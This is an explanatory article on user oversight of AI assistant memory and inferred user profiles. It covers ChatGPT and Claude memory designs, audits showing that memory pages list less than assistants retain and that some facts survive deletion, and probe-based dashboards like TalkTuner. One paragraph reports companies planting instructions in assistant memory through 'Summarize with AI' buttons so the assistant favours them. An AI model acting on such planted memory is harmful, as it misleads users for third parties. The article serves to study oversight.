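# Can end users oversee what an AI system stores and infers about them?

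## What a user would oversee, and the steps of the job

AI assistants built on large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, now carry information about their users from one conversation to the next. This feature, usually called memory, saves people from explaining themselves again in every new chat. It also leaves a company's software holding a growing description of each person, parts of which may be wrong, out of date or too private to use. Companies, researchers and regulators often propose letting users see and correct that description. This would make an ordinary user, with no special training and no access beyond what the product shows, the overseer of part of an AI system.

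Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her write an email moving a meeting, and mentions that she has a hospital appointment about epilepsy. The assistant saves a note that she has epilepsy. Two months later she asks for help with a message to a new manager about a site visit, and the draft says that her condition makes driving difficult. If she sends it without reading it closely, her employer learns something she had not chosen to share. Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, warns that a private medical remark could end up in a work email in this way. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, found health information in the ChatGPT memories of 35% of the people they studied, and found that 96% of all entries were saved without an explicit request from the user.

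### Four things called internal state

"Internal state" means whatever a system holds about a user. The system could hold the remark about epilepsy in four places, which differ in whether a person can read the contents, how long they last and who has access to them.

The most familiar is the saved memory, a short written note that the assistant keeps and can reuse. ChatGPT users can find theirs in a list in the settings. Claude users have topic files that they can open, edit or delete, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. These notes last until someone removes them. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory saved from it, and the company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Claude's notes also remain after the chat is deleted. For workplace accounts, Anthropic states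 that an organization's owners cannot view an individual's memories, but also that administrators can export all memory. Claude does not store health topics unless the user switches that on, so the same remark about health might leave a note in one product and none in another.

An assistant can also draw on old conversations without having written a note, which is called chat-history reference. The user can reread her old chats, but she has no list of the parts the assistant will use. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can reference this way. If she turns the setting off, the company schedules the information it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but the chats themselves stay. She mostly sees what the assistant draws on when it uses it. Claude shows each search of past chats as a visible step and links to the conversations it found. ChatGPT may list sources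 under an answer, though OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. The woman in the example might therefore not learn that the assistant was using her old remark until it had already shaped the draft.

Written profiles that the system revises by itself are newer. ChatGPT's original saved memories, launched in April 2024, came only from the conversation in progress. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, first released in April 2025 and much expanded in June 2026, that works across many conversations and keeps rewriting the assistant's stored memories. For example, after the date of a planned trip to Singapore passes, the process rewrites the entry to say that the user took the trip. Such examples suggest that the profile is text, but the user reads a summary of it, which OpenAI says may omit details. Entries have no fixed lifetime because any revision can replace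 them.

This rewriting can be examined more closely in open-source systems, because anyone can read their code. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examined twelve such projects. An assistant called Sentient can run maintenance after a period of user inactivity, merging duplicate records, resolving contradictions and sometimes updating its description of the user. OpenClaw has an optional job that writes recent material into a lasting memory file without notifying anyone. A component called Ombre Brain scores memories for importance and emotional intensity and archives those with low scores, so a formula determines how long a fact stays in use. The projects also differ in what they accept as a fact about the user. GAIA accepts only the user's own statements as evidence, while Miru stores impressions that the model forms from the dialogue. For example, "user has epilepsy" would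 record something the user said, while "user is anxious about her health" would be the system's inference. Users can't tell from a reply which of the two it is based on. The paper is based on reading the code without running it, so it can show what these systems allow, but not how often it happens.

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text. Once the remark about epilepsy, or a note derived from it, is in the text the model is processing, some activations may encode it. They may also encode things the text doesn't state. *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) gives an example from Portuguese, where speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they are addressing. ChatGPT used masculine forms with one user until she mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to feminine ones. Viégas and Wattenberg guessed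 that the network contained a "User Model" with a gender feature that had just changed value, but at the time they had no direct evidence of such a model in any large system.

Activations are numbers rather than text, and most exist only while the system is working on an answer. OpenAI's service for developers, however, saves some of them to avoid recomputing them, and developers can choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours. Ordinary users see none of these numbers. Researchers with access to a model's internals can apply a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property, such as the user's age, from the activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description.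 A good reconstruction suggests that the description carried real information. But Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can check directly whether a given explanation is accurate, so a user could not be sure how far to trust one.

### Oversight and its six steps

Oversight here means being able to find a fault in what the system holds, judge it, have it corrected and confirm the correction. Seeing the material is only part of that. If the woman in the example can read the note about epilepsy but has no way to remove it, she doesn't have oversight. The job has six steps.

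1. Obtain a complete record. The system has to produce everything it holds about her, inferences included, in a form she can read. Anthropic states that its list of topics shows everything in Claude's memory; OpenAI states that its summary does not show everything in ChatGPT's. A summary can be clear and still fail here, because the fault may sit in the part it leaves out.
2. Look at it. She has to know that the page exists, be able to find it and have some reason to go there. The note about epilepsy causes no visible trouble before the email to her manager, so nothing prompts a visit.
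3. Keep paying attention. Both assistants add to or revise their records as she goes on using them, which means that a check in March tells her little about June. She needs either the habit of returning or notices that she still reads after the twentieth one.
4. Judge each item. She has to decide whether it is true, whether it is still true, and whether she wants the assistant to use it and for what. For an inference she also needs to know what it came from.
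5. Correct it. The control has to reach every copy. In ChatGPT the same fact may sit in a saved memory, the summary, an old chat, an uploaded file and a connected email account, and OpenAI tells users to remove it from each.
6. Verify the correction. She needs evidence that the system now behaves differently, and a changed entry does not supply it. Joshi repeatedly told ChatGPT to ask questions one at a time. The instruction duly appeared among the saved memories, and the assistant still did not reliably follow it. That is one person's experience with a 2025 version, but it shows how the written record and the behavior can come apart.

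The whole job succeeds only if every step does, so moderate weakness at each one adds up. As an illustration, if each of the six steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job would succeed about 26% of the time (0.8 to the sixth power). In practice the steps depend on one another, and oversight of some kinds of internal state fails much earlier. For example, users of today's mainstream assistants cannot complete even the first step for activations.

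### Who wants users to do this, and why

The oldest version of the idea comes from data protection law. The law gives people rights over their data, such as the right to see it, to refuse some uses and to have it erased, and relies on them to exercise those rights. Legal scholars call this privacy self-management. The reasoning is that people differ in what they mind others knowing, so each person should decide for themselves. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes a right to obtain a copy of the personal data a company processes. Participants in the study by Dash and colleagues used this right to request their own ChatGPT records, which they then donated.

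In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose extending this kind of regulation to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user under limited supervision. They examined 22 such systems and identified six interface patterns that a regulator could require. One is memory that users can inspect, change, delete from and add to. The argument for regulating the interface is that a developer who must offer an edit control must also build a memory that people can edit, much as marketing email rules in several countries oblige senders to provide a working one-click unsubscribe.

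They give several reasons for singling out memory. It may contain private information that the user does not want reflected in the agent's output, or that an attacker could extract. It may also contain mistaken inferences that will remain until they are corrected. And an agent that holds information its user cannot see puts the user at a disadvantage, which shared access would partly reduce. They also want rules against burying the controls in a settings menu, such as a limit on how many clicks it takes to reach them. Many developers already offer such controls because customers like them, but without a legal requirement a company could drop them for convenience or after an unfavorable product test.

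Feng, Kim and colleagues based this proposal on a survey of designs. They did not test whether people who can edit an AI system's memory find the errors in it, and they ask for studies of how such rules affect users in case the rules backfire. Some agents require the user to watch while the agent handles a bank account or an inbox. The paper compares this to requiring drivers of partly automated cars to keep their hands on the wheel, because people can comply while thinking about something else.

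A third group of proposals concerns activations. In a 2023 essay, Viégas and Wattenberg argue that a chatbot should display its internal state while it runs, much as cars have gas gauges and ovens have thermometers. A 53-year-old in London who asks for clothing advice would want to know if the system was answering as though to a teenager in Cleveland, and such a mistake would matter more with medical or legal questions. They called the argument "tentative and untested." *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a working prototype, TalkTuner, built on the principle that lay users as well as experts should have access to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these networks. In *Dashboards for AI* (2025), Viégas and Wattenberg give their argument more technical support and add that displays would help people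 judge how far to trust a system and could lead to controls that keep children safer.

Companies offer a more practical reason, which is that no default suits everyone. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which one person would call private medical information and another would want included in every meal plan. Joshua Joseph and Kevin Frazier make a political argument, quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), that whoever decides what an assistant remembers also affects the balance of power between individuals and corporations.

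### What the user knows better than anyone

The best argument for giving users the job is Joshi's point that an assistant operates in the context of a person's life, a subject on which users are "by definition, the primary experts". The appointment behind the note about epilepsy may have been her mother's, with her only driving, or it may have been for a test that came back negative. An engineer at the company could read the note, and even the conversation behind it, and be unable to tell, but she would know immediately. She also knows whether she still lives in Leeds, has left her husband or has stopped eating meat, so even a skilled outside auditor can't replace her in checking entries like these.

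A user's advantage shrinks as entries move from facts about her to assessments of her. Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a coding assistant that accurately estimates a programmer's skill, and note that some people would find it insulting to see the estimate displayed. A programmer who raises that estimate may make the record less accurate. Even a user who knows that an entry is true can't tell from that what the system will do with it. Joshi favors more user control but says it "isn't a silver bullet" and needs safeguards in the design and broader oversight.

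The user has no special knowledge about some entries because they aren't about her, such as a note that a firm is a reliable authority on health. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Microsoft security researchers found 31 companies trying to plant instructions in assistants' memories through "Summarize with AI" buttons, so that the assistant would treat the company as a trusted source or recommend its products first. The user might notice that she never asked for such an entry, but that is hardly a warning sign if nearly all entries are saved without a request, as they were in the records Dash and colleagues studied.

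Overseeing a system's safety for other people is a different job. Viégas and Wattenberg would like a dashboard to also show the system's model of itself, perhaps including features related to deception. A user could not check a deception reading against her own knowledge, as she can check a displayed age, and would need the same technical evidence as anyone else. Her interests may also diverge from those of the people at risk. A user who intended to hurt someone, for example, would have reason to delete a record she knew was accurate. In rare high-risk situations, OpenAI makes limited use of context for safety. The memory controls don't cover this use, so turning memory off does not disable it.

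## What an assistant's memory page shows and leaves out

### How ChatGPT writes a note and reuses it

ChatGPT can save a note about the user in the middle of a conversation. While preparing an answer, its model can call tools, which are small programs for jobs such as running code or making an image. One tool, named "bio", stores the notes, and Dash and colleagues found traces of it in the donated account records. The model sends bio a short text, which might be "User has epilepsy" for the woman in the example. The tool adds the text to her saved memories and returns the phrase "model set context updated".

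*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2024) says that ChatGPT can save a detail when the user asks or pick one up itself. For example, a parent who mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish may later get a jellyfish in a party hat when she asks for a birthday card. It also says that OpenAI was steering ChatGPT away from saving sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. In September 2024, OpenAI added a "Memory updated" notice, which appears in the chat when ChatGPT saves something and leads to the full list of memories.

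OpenAI's current help pages differ on how a note gets onto the list of saved memories. *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes saved memories as details that the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. The longer page on memory also includes details that ChatGPT saves as useful context. When Dash and colleagues typed "I prefer work life balance", without asking ChatGPT to save anything, it saved a note. A user who had read only the shorter page would expect the list to contain only what she had asked ChatGPT to remember, so she would have less reason to check it.

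A stored note affects an answer only if the software passes it to the model. A language model starts each chat with no trace of earlier ones, so ChatGPT adds text about the user to what the model reads before answering. Saved notes enter new chats this way, as Garimella explains in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, and a detail from a chat about dinner can affect a later answer about work or money. Details from old chats can also be added. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT looks for such material only when it is likely to improve the answer. It may also use what it finds to word a web search, such as by adding a dietary preference to a search for restaurants. The user doesn't see the added text in the chat window.

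### From a list of notes to a summary

A user can check a list of separate notes fairly easily, since she can read each one and delete it. In April 2025, ChatGPT began to use past chats as well, so the list became a less complete guide to what it draws on. *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (Axios, 2025) reported three months later that OpenAI still said users had full control over their memories. According to the company, they could delete any memory in the settings, delete the associated chat, or tell ChatGPT what to forget. The article also quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who did not want his fondness for dogs in pelican costumes to affect prompts for real work. His complaint is about where the assistant uses that information, even if it is accurate, and a list of saved notes doesn't show which old chats will affect which new ones.

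The Dreaming redesign of June 2026 makes the page even less like a list, since users now read a summary of a profile that keeps changing. OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. It advises users who want to know more about some area to ask the model. Users can type a correction or highlight a passage and correct it there. A button marked "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a subject less often but does not delete the original source.

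Some users dislike the change. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user describes using the notes as a "lightweight configuration layer" and choosing ChatGPT over its competitors largely because of them. Some accounts can switch back to the old list. OpenAI says it redesigned the feature partly because entries in that list became outdated. But the old notes stay as the user last saw them, while the new summary updates itself.

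The list of sources under an answer is also recent. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that OpenAI introduced it in May as "memory sources". Users can now open an old chat or email from the list, correct or delete a saved memory, and mark a source as relevant or not relevant. This is probably the most useful display for the woman with the work email, because it could alert her just before the note about epilepsy did harm. But the list would have to include that note, and she would have to open the list before sending the draft.

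Other controls limit where information can be used. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list three changes within six weeks in 2026. Since 14 August, users have been able to restrict an existing project, a folder of related chats, to its own memory. Since 27 August, they have also been able to let a temporary chat use their existing memories, though the chat still creates no new memories unless they save it. On 21 September, OpenAI added a Privacy Center that gathers explanations and links, but the controls themselves stayed in the settings. Each change is reasonable, but a user who learned the controls in July would have had to relearn some of them by October.

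Other companies arrange their memory controls differently. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) went through the controls of five assistants in June and July 2026. Claude's settings had a page for managing memory. Microsoft's Copilot also had one, with a button for deleting everything, but its chat history controls were in the account's privacy settings. Google's instructions for Gemini described a page for managing memory, but the researchers could not find the option in their accounts and deleted the activity history instead. All of these assistants had memory on by default. The researchers' original list also included Meta AI and Perplexity, but both dropped long-term memory during the study.

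### What the notes contain

Two studies of donated ChatGPT records counted the notes saved about each user. Dash and colleagues recruited 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had each held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT over at least 90 days. They found 2,050 notes in 65 of the accounts, or about 32 for each person who had any. Garimella analyzed a larger and more international set of more than 1,200 accounts and found 12,112 notes belonging to 766 people, an average of 15.8, though about a quarter of the 766 had only one or two. Both counts cover the history of an account, so they may include notes that the user has since deleted. Most people could read 16 short notes in a couple of minutes, so if they don't check their saved memories, the length of the list is unlikely to be the reason.

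The figure of 96% for notes saved without a request comes from a keyword search. Dash and colleagues searched the message before each note for terms such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget", and found them in 84 cases, or 4%. This search misses requests phrased in other words. It may also miss some in other languages, because the terms the paper lists are all English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in another language. It can also count a message that contains "save" for an unrelated reason. Garimella used a language model, GPT-5, to label the notes and found signs of an explicit request in only 0.6%. By either estimate, the model saves almost all notes without an explicit request. Many of these notes may still be welcome, since people who like being remembered don't necessarily ask for it each time.

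About 28% of the notes in the smaller study contained personal data, and 7% contained data on health, religion or other categories that the law protects more strictly, according to another model, GPT-4o, which labeled the notes using the GDPR's definitions. To test the labels, two of the researchers classified 100 notes by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model 74% of the time, so the 28% and 7% figures are rough. The GDPR also defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, which arguably covers almost every note in someone's account. It is safer to read the 28% as the share of notes with an identifying detail, such as a name or an occupation.

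The 52% of notes counted as psychological include both intimate observations and everyday plans. The researchers used seven categories from psychology for what goes on in a person's mind, including emotions, beliefs and intentions. Nearly three quarters of the psychological notes fell under desires, which includes ordinary preferences and goals. One note recorded that a user had been lonely at times despite having friends and family. Another, "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation", was counted under intentions. GPT-4o and the human checkers agreed on these labels 93% of the time, so the categories are fairly reliable.

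Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the notes are "directly grounded" in what the user said. However, the 84% is the average share of a note's words that occurred anywhere in the user's conversations and earlier notes. The average was 47% when they compared each note only with the message that triggered it. Matching words against the full history is a weak test of accuracy, because a long history contains most common words. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." All three words might well occur somewhere in that person's history, although the user had never said they liked the band.

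A better guide is GPT-4o's rating of whether each note followed from the conversations. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported notes may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o did not have access to. If the same rates held in Garimella's sample, a list of 16 notes would contain one or two with weak support or none. A note can also match the conversation but be wrong about the person, as "User has epilepsy" would be if the appointment was for the woman's mother.

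Garimella found that about 65% of notes held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about working style. But one note contained a student's database username and password, and others listed psychiatric drugs with their doses. Identifying information about someone else, such as a child's age or a spouse's employer, appeared in 5.8% of notes, spread over more than a quarter of the users. Those people cannot see the notes or ask for changes, so the account holder is the only person outside the company who could notice a mistake about them. Garimella also points out that notes that are harmless separately may identify someone when combined, as a city, an employer and a pregnant wife's first name might. A user judging entries one at a time could easily overlook this. Garimella calls the work a first pass and says the labels may contain errors.

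Both studies examined notes that ChatGPT had written with its memory tool, which the old list was built to display. The studies can show how good the listed entries are, but it takes a different kind of test to find out whether an assistant also uses facts it does not list.

### How much the page leaves out

Jarin and colleagues ran such a test with two invented personas, so they knew exactly what each assistant had been told. Each persona had 83 attributes in 11 categories, from age and diet to bank details, illnesses and criminal records. They chose rare but plausible values because an assistant is unlikely to guess an unusual disease or surname. They then opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion app, and fed each persona's details into about 13 ordinary conversations of 10 to 14 turns. For example, the persona might ask for help with an email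 or a health question and mention some details along the way. In this part of the study, they didn't ask the assistants to remember anything.

The researchers next deleted the chat history but kept the memory, and checked what was left in three ways. They read the memory page if there was one, asked general questions such as "What do you remember about me?", and asked separately whether the assistant remembered each attribute and, if so, exactly what it was. They repeated the questions three times and counted an attribute as stored if any of the three methods produced the correct value at least once. A language model compared the answers with the true values, and it was right 99% of the time in a sample of 500 that people had also labeled.

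| Assistant | Stored (found by any route) | Listed on the memory page | Given in reply to a general question | Share of stored attributes that the page listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 31.3% | 49% |
| Replika | about 59% | 38.6% | 42.2% | 65% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 18.1% | 0% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 6.0% | 81% |

The first three columns of figures are percentages of the 83 attributes. The last column is calculated from them by division, and Replika's storage figure is calculated from the average the paper gives for all five.

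The paper's abstract gives the gap between visible and stored memory as "around 20% on average". This is a difference in percentage points. On average, specific questions revealed 21.2 points more of the 83 attributes than the memory pages listed. It doesn't mean that the pages showed about 80% of what the assistants had stored. Counting each assistant separately, the five stored 203 attributes and listed 86 of them, so someone who read every page would have seen 42% of what the researchers could find. ChatGPT listed 33 out of 67, and Claude listed 21 out of 26.

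Asking the assistant, as OpenAI suggests, did not close the gap. ChatGPT's answers to the general questions contained 26 attributes, fewer than its page listed, and Claude's contained five. Gemini's and Copilot's answers contained more than their pages, but only because the pages listed nothing. The specific questions worked best overall, but a real user has to suspect that an item is there before she can ask about it. About 71% of the attributes appeared at least once in ChatGPT's answers to specific questions, but only 35% of the individual answers contained the right value, so someone who asked once whether ChatGPT remembered her diagnosis could easily get a false no.

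Inferring what an assistant stores from its answers has several weaknesses. The researchers describe no control account that had never heard the persona's details, so the rate of lucky guesses is unknown. Luck is unlikely to explain a correct answer about a rare disease, but it could more easily explain one about marital status or first language. An assistant could also work out an unlisted fact from listed ones, such as a home region from an employer. The counting rule also favors the questions, which had several chances to bring out an attribute. All of these would make the gap look larger than it is. But if an assistant refused to state a fact it held, or failed to retrieve it, storage would look smaller than it is.

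Some of what ChatGPT had derived from past chats may also have survived when the researchers deleted those chats, because OpenAI allows up to 30 days for deleting it. In that case, part of ChatGPT's gap would come from chat-history reference, which OpenAI openly describes as separate from the saved list. OpenAI planned to bring the new memory system to free accounts, the kind used in the study, in June and July 2026, while the study was under way. The researchers mention deleting entries under "saved memories", which suggests they saw the old list, but the system behind it may have been changing as they worked.

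The sample was also small and unusual. Few people tell an assistant 83 things about themselves in 13 conversations, and the paper covers no paid accounts, so the percentages could be quite different for a typical user. The audit does show that assistants stated accurate and fairly obscure facts that were missing from the page where a user would look for them. Such facts could end up in a user's work email whether they came from a hidden profile or from the remains of old chats, so the source matters little to her until she tries to remove them. The audit could not determine the source because it had no access to the companies' servers. It would also have missed any fact that a company kept but that never appeared in an answer.

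Claude's memory page came closest to the complete page that Anthropic describes. Specific questions about the 83 attributes revealed no more of them in total than the page did, although five appeared only in the answers. Claude also stored the least overall, but it kept every financial attribute.

### What remained after deleting everything

In the last stage, the researchers used each product's controls to delete both the chats and the saved memories, waited 48 hours and repeated the specific questions. The figures below are the percentages of answers that contained the correct value, so they are not directly comparable with the storage figures above.

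| Assistant | Chats deleted, memory kept | Chats and memory deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |

Deletion worked almost completely for Claude and Gemini. It made hardly any difference for Copilot, which is consistent with Copilot having no visible entries to delete. ChatGPT still gave the right value about three quarters as often as before, so most of its correct answers evidently did not depend on the saved notes. Across its tests, it still disclosed that a persona had ulcerative colitis, was estranged from their parents and had been approved for a US work visa. It could not plausibly have guessed all three. The paper's broader claim that all five assistants still leaked something after deletion relies partly on its other experiments, since Gemini disclosed nothing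 in this one.

Slow deletion might account for some of what remained, since the researchers waited only 48 hours and OpenAI allows itself 30 days. Gemini's results also suggest that time matters. The researchers could not find its memory page, so they deleted the activity history in both stages, yet the rate fell from 10.3% to zero. If ChatGPT's rate would also have reached zero within a month, OpenAI was keeping to its published schedule, and a user who checked after two days would have wrongly concluded that deletion had failed. If it would have stayed near 27%, the delete button did not do what users had every reason to expect. Repeating the questions after 30 days would have shown which was true, but the audit stopped at 48 hours.

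## Showing users the model's internal picture of them

A memory page can list only what a system has saved. While a model reads a conversation, it may also form a picture of the user in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A few research groups have built displays that turn some of these numbers into labels for ordinary users, such as "female, 94%". In principle, a user could then notice a wrong assumption before it affected an answer, even if the assistant had never saved it. This works only if the labels reflect the information the model actually uses, and a high accuracy figure is not enough to show that they do.

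### From activations to a label

Building a display starts with labeled conversations, for which the researchers already know the user's age, gender or whatever else they want to show. They run each conversation through the model, save the activations at a fixed point, usually the end of the text, and train a probe to predict the label from them. The usual kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

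p = σ(θ · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights and θ · x is the weighted sum. For example, training might adjust the weights until p is close to 1 for conversations with women and close to 0 for the rest. In a new conversation, the software recomputes p after each message. A weighted sum of 2 gives p = 0.88, which the display can show as 88%.

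Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, used a related method to display traits of the chatbot itself, such as empathy. They had a model answer the same questions under instructions to be empathetic and under instructions to be detached. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The result, v, is a direction that runs from detached to empathetic. The score for a new activation, a, measures how far it lies along that direction:

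s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

Suppose a model had only two activations at each point, instead of thousands. If the activations averaged (3, 2) for the empathetic answers and (1, 1) for the detached ones, then v = (2, 1), and ‖v‖², the sum of its squared entries, is 5. When a user's message produces the activations (1, 2), the weighted sum is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, so the score is 4/5 = 0.8. If her next message produces (−1, 1), the sum is −1 and the score falls to −0.2. To make scores comparable between traits, Karny and colleagues divided each score by the most extreme value seen in test conversations. If the extremes for empathy were 1.6 and −0.8, the display would change from 50% empathetic to 25% unempathetic.

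Researchers can also use a direction to change an answer, a technique they call steering. Adding v to the second activation gives (−1, 1) + (2, 1) = (1, 2), which raises the score back to 0.8. The model then continues computing from the altered numbers. If the direction affects what the model writes, the reply should become warmer, even though the user's message is the same.

### TalkTuner

The prototype in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* was the first such display tried on users. It reads four attributes (age, gender, education and socioeconomic status) from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. It shows the most likely category for each attribute with a percentage. Users can pin a category, which steers the model and produces a new answer.

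The researchers could not find real conversations labeled with these attributes, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write about 13,900 of them. A typical instruction was to invent a conversation with a male user and make sure it reflected his gender. GPT-4's guesses from the finished conversations matched the intended label 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. The team dropped a non-binary category because the invented conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

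To take a reading, the software adds the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" after the user's last message and applies the probe at that point. The display therefore shows the model's state when it is prompted to guess about the user, which may differ from its state when it is about to answer the user's question. On conversations held back from training, the probes used for readings were right 94% to 98% of the time. The researchers trained a second set of probes for steering, using activations from the end of the user's message, and these were right 91% to 96% of the time.

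The researchers tested steering with 30 questions for each attribute, including one about how to style hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, with its activations pushed toward opposite groups, and GPT-4 tried to match each answer to its group. It succeeded every time for age and education, 97% of the time for socioeconomic status and 93% for gender. Steering changed the content of some answers as well as their tone. Asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but when the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

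Nineteen people then tried the prototype, asking for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Sixteen were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology. After six turns, the display was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). There were only eight men and eleven women, so a few individuals could account for much of that gap.

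The 78% is also less impressive than it sounds. All 19 participants had at least a college degree, and probably all were between 18 and 64, which the display treated as one age group. A display that always read "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right 86% of the time. TalkTuner started from "unknown" and had to infer users' attributes, but a group this uniform can't show how well it distinguishes between people.

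Nearly half of the participants noticed biased answers from the chatbot, often by changing a setting and asking again. One man requested a 10-day itinerary for the Maldives and, with his status set to low, got one for 8 days. Three participants found that the answers were more detailed when they set the gender to male. A fourth participant, a woman who also got better answers that way, said it made her sad that the settings that produced them "didn't actually match my profile".

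The man with the Maldives itinerary also kept getting suggestions for dresses, while the display showed that the model had inferred he was a woman. The researchers saw several cases like this, where the label was wrong about the user but consistent with the chatbot's behavior. For oversight, it matters more that a label matches the model's inference than that it matches the person, because users need to find the wrong inferences. The accuracy figures above measure only how well the labels match the person.

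Seeing the labels could raise or lower participants' trust in the chatbot. Ten participants linked their trust to how accurate its picture of them was, and many who discovered stereotyped answers trusted it less. Participants strongly wanted to see the labels (6.1 out of 7 on average), although five described seeing them as uncomfortable.

### The person or the words

In a talk, Viégas (2024), one of TalkTuner's designers, asked whether the probes had found "a world model or a word model". The probe for socioeconomic status predicts a wealthy user from the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The model may have inferred that the user is wealthy, but its activations also encode the words in the message, so the probe may only have learned that some words are associated with wealth.

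In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how accurately a user's attributes could be predicted from the text of their conversations alone. Garg trained a simple classifier on TalkTuner's released conversations, using the frequencies of words, pairs of words and strings of two to four characters. The classifier had no access to a language model or its activations. The table compares its accuracy with the published accuracy of TalkTuner's probes.

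| Attribute | Text alone (95% interval) | TalkTuner's display probe | TalkTuner's steering probe | Text alone, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

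All four display probes score within the interval for text alone, and all four steering probes score below the classifier's figure. The classifier did about as well (0.91 to 0.98) when it saw only the user's messages, so the clues were in what the invented users wrote. It did worse on conversations written by a different model (last column), which suggests that some of those clues were habits of the model that wrote the original conversations. Garg did not run the same test on TalkTuner's probes, so their performance might have dropped less.

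Given this result, the accuracy figures are much weaker evidence than they seemed that the model has an internal picture of the user. If a conversation was written to make the user's gender obvious, any method that can detect words will find it, so a probe's success is little evidence of what else the model has computed. As Garg points out, the model may still have a picture of the user. Testing this would require conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute.

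The steering results are separate evidence because both answers about Hawaii came from the same question, so a difference in the user's wording can't explain why one of them ruled out direct flights. The probe had identified something in the activations that influenced the answer, but it is less clear that this represents the user. A direction learned from conversations with wealthy characters might represent luxury in general, and GPT-4 would still classify an answer full of expensive hotels as one for a wealthy person. Further tests are needed to establish what the direction represents.

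### Evidence that models form a picture of the user

Some later experiments separate what users say about themselves from the stereotypes they fit. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, criticized TalkTuner's training data for mixing the two. They built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them through three open models. In some conversations, the simulated user first stated an attribute. All of them then covered either neutral subjects or ones that research associates with a particular group. They trained the probes only on the introductions, so the probes could not pick up the stereotypes.

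All three models mostly retained what the user had stated. But when the user stated nothing, stereotyped topics shifted the readings, especially for gender and race. For some groups, this happened even when the user had explicitly stated otherwise. In one example, a user said he was male, but after he talked about hobbies such as clothing design, the model came to treat him as a woman. Steering with the probe's weights moved the reading back toward what the user had said. Some of the models also avoided naming a user's demographic group when asked directly, so users could not have found the problem by asking.

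However, probes trained on plain statements do badly in ordinary conversation. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on stated or stereotyped cues in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. The probes' macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every category equal weight, was 0.98 to 0.99 on similar cues but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. A display based on such probes could look nearly perfect in the laboratory but be wrong much of the time in use.

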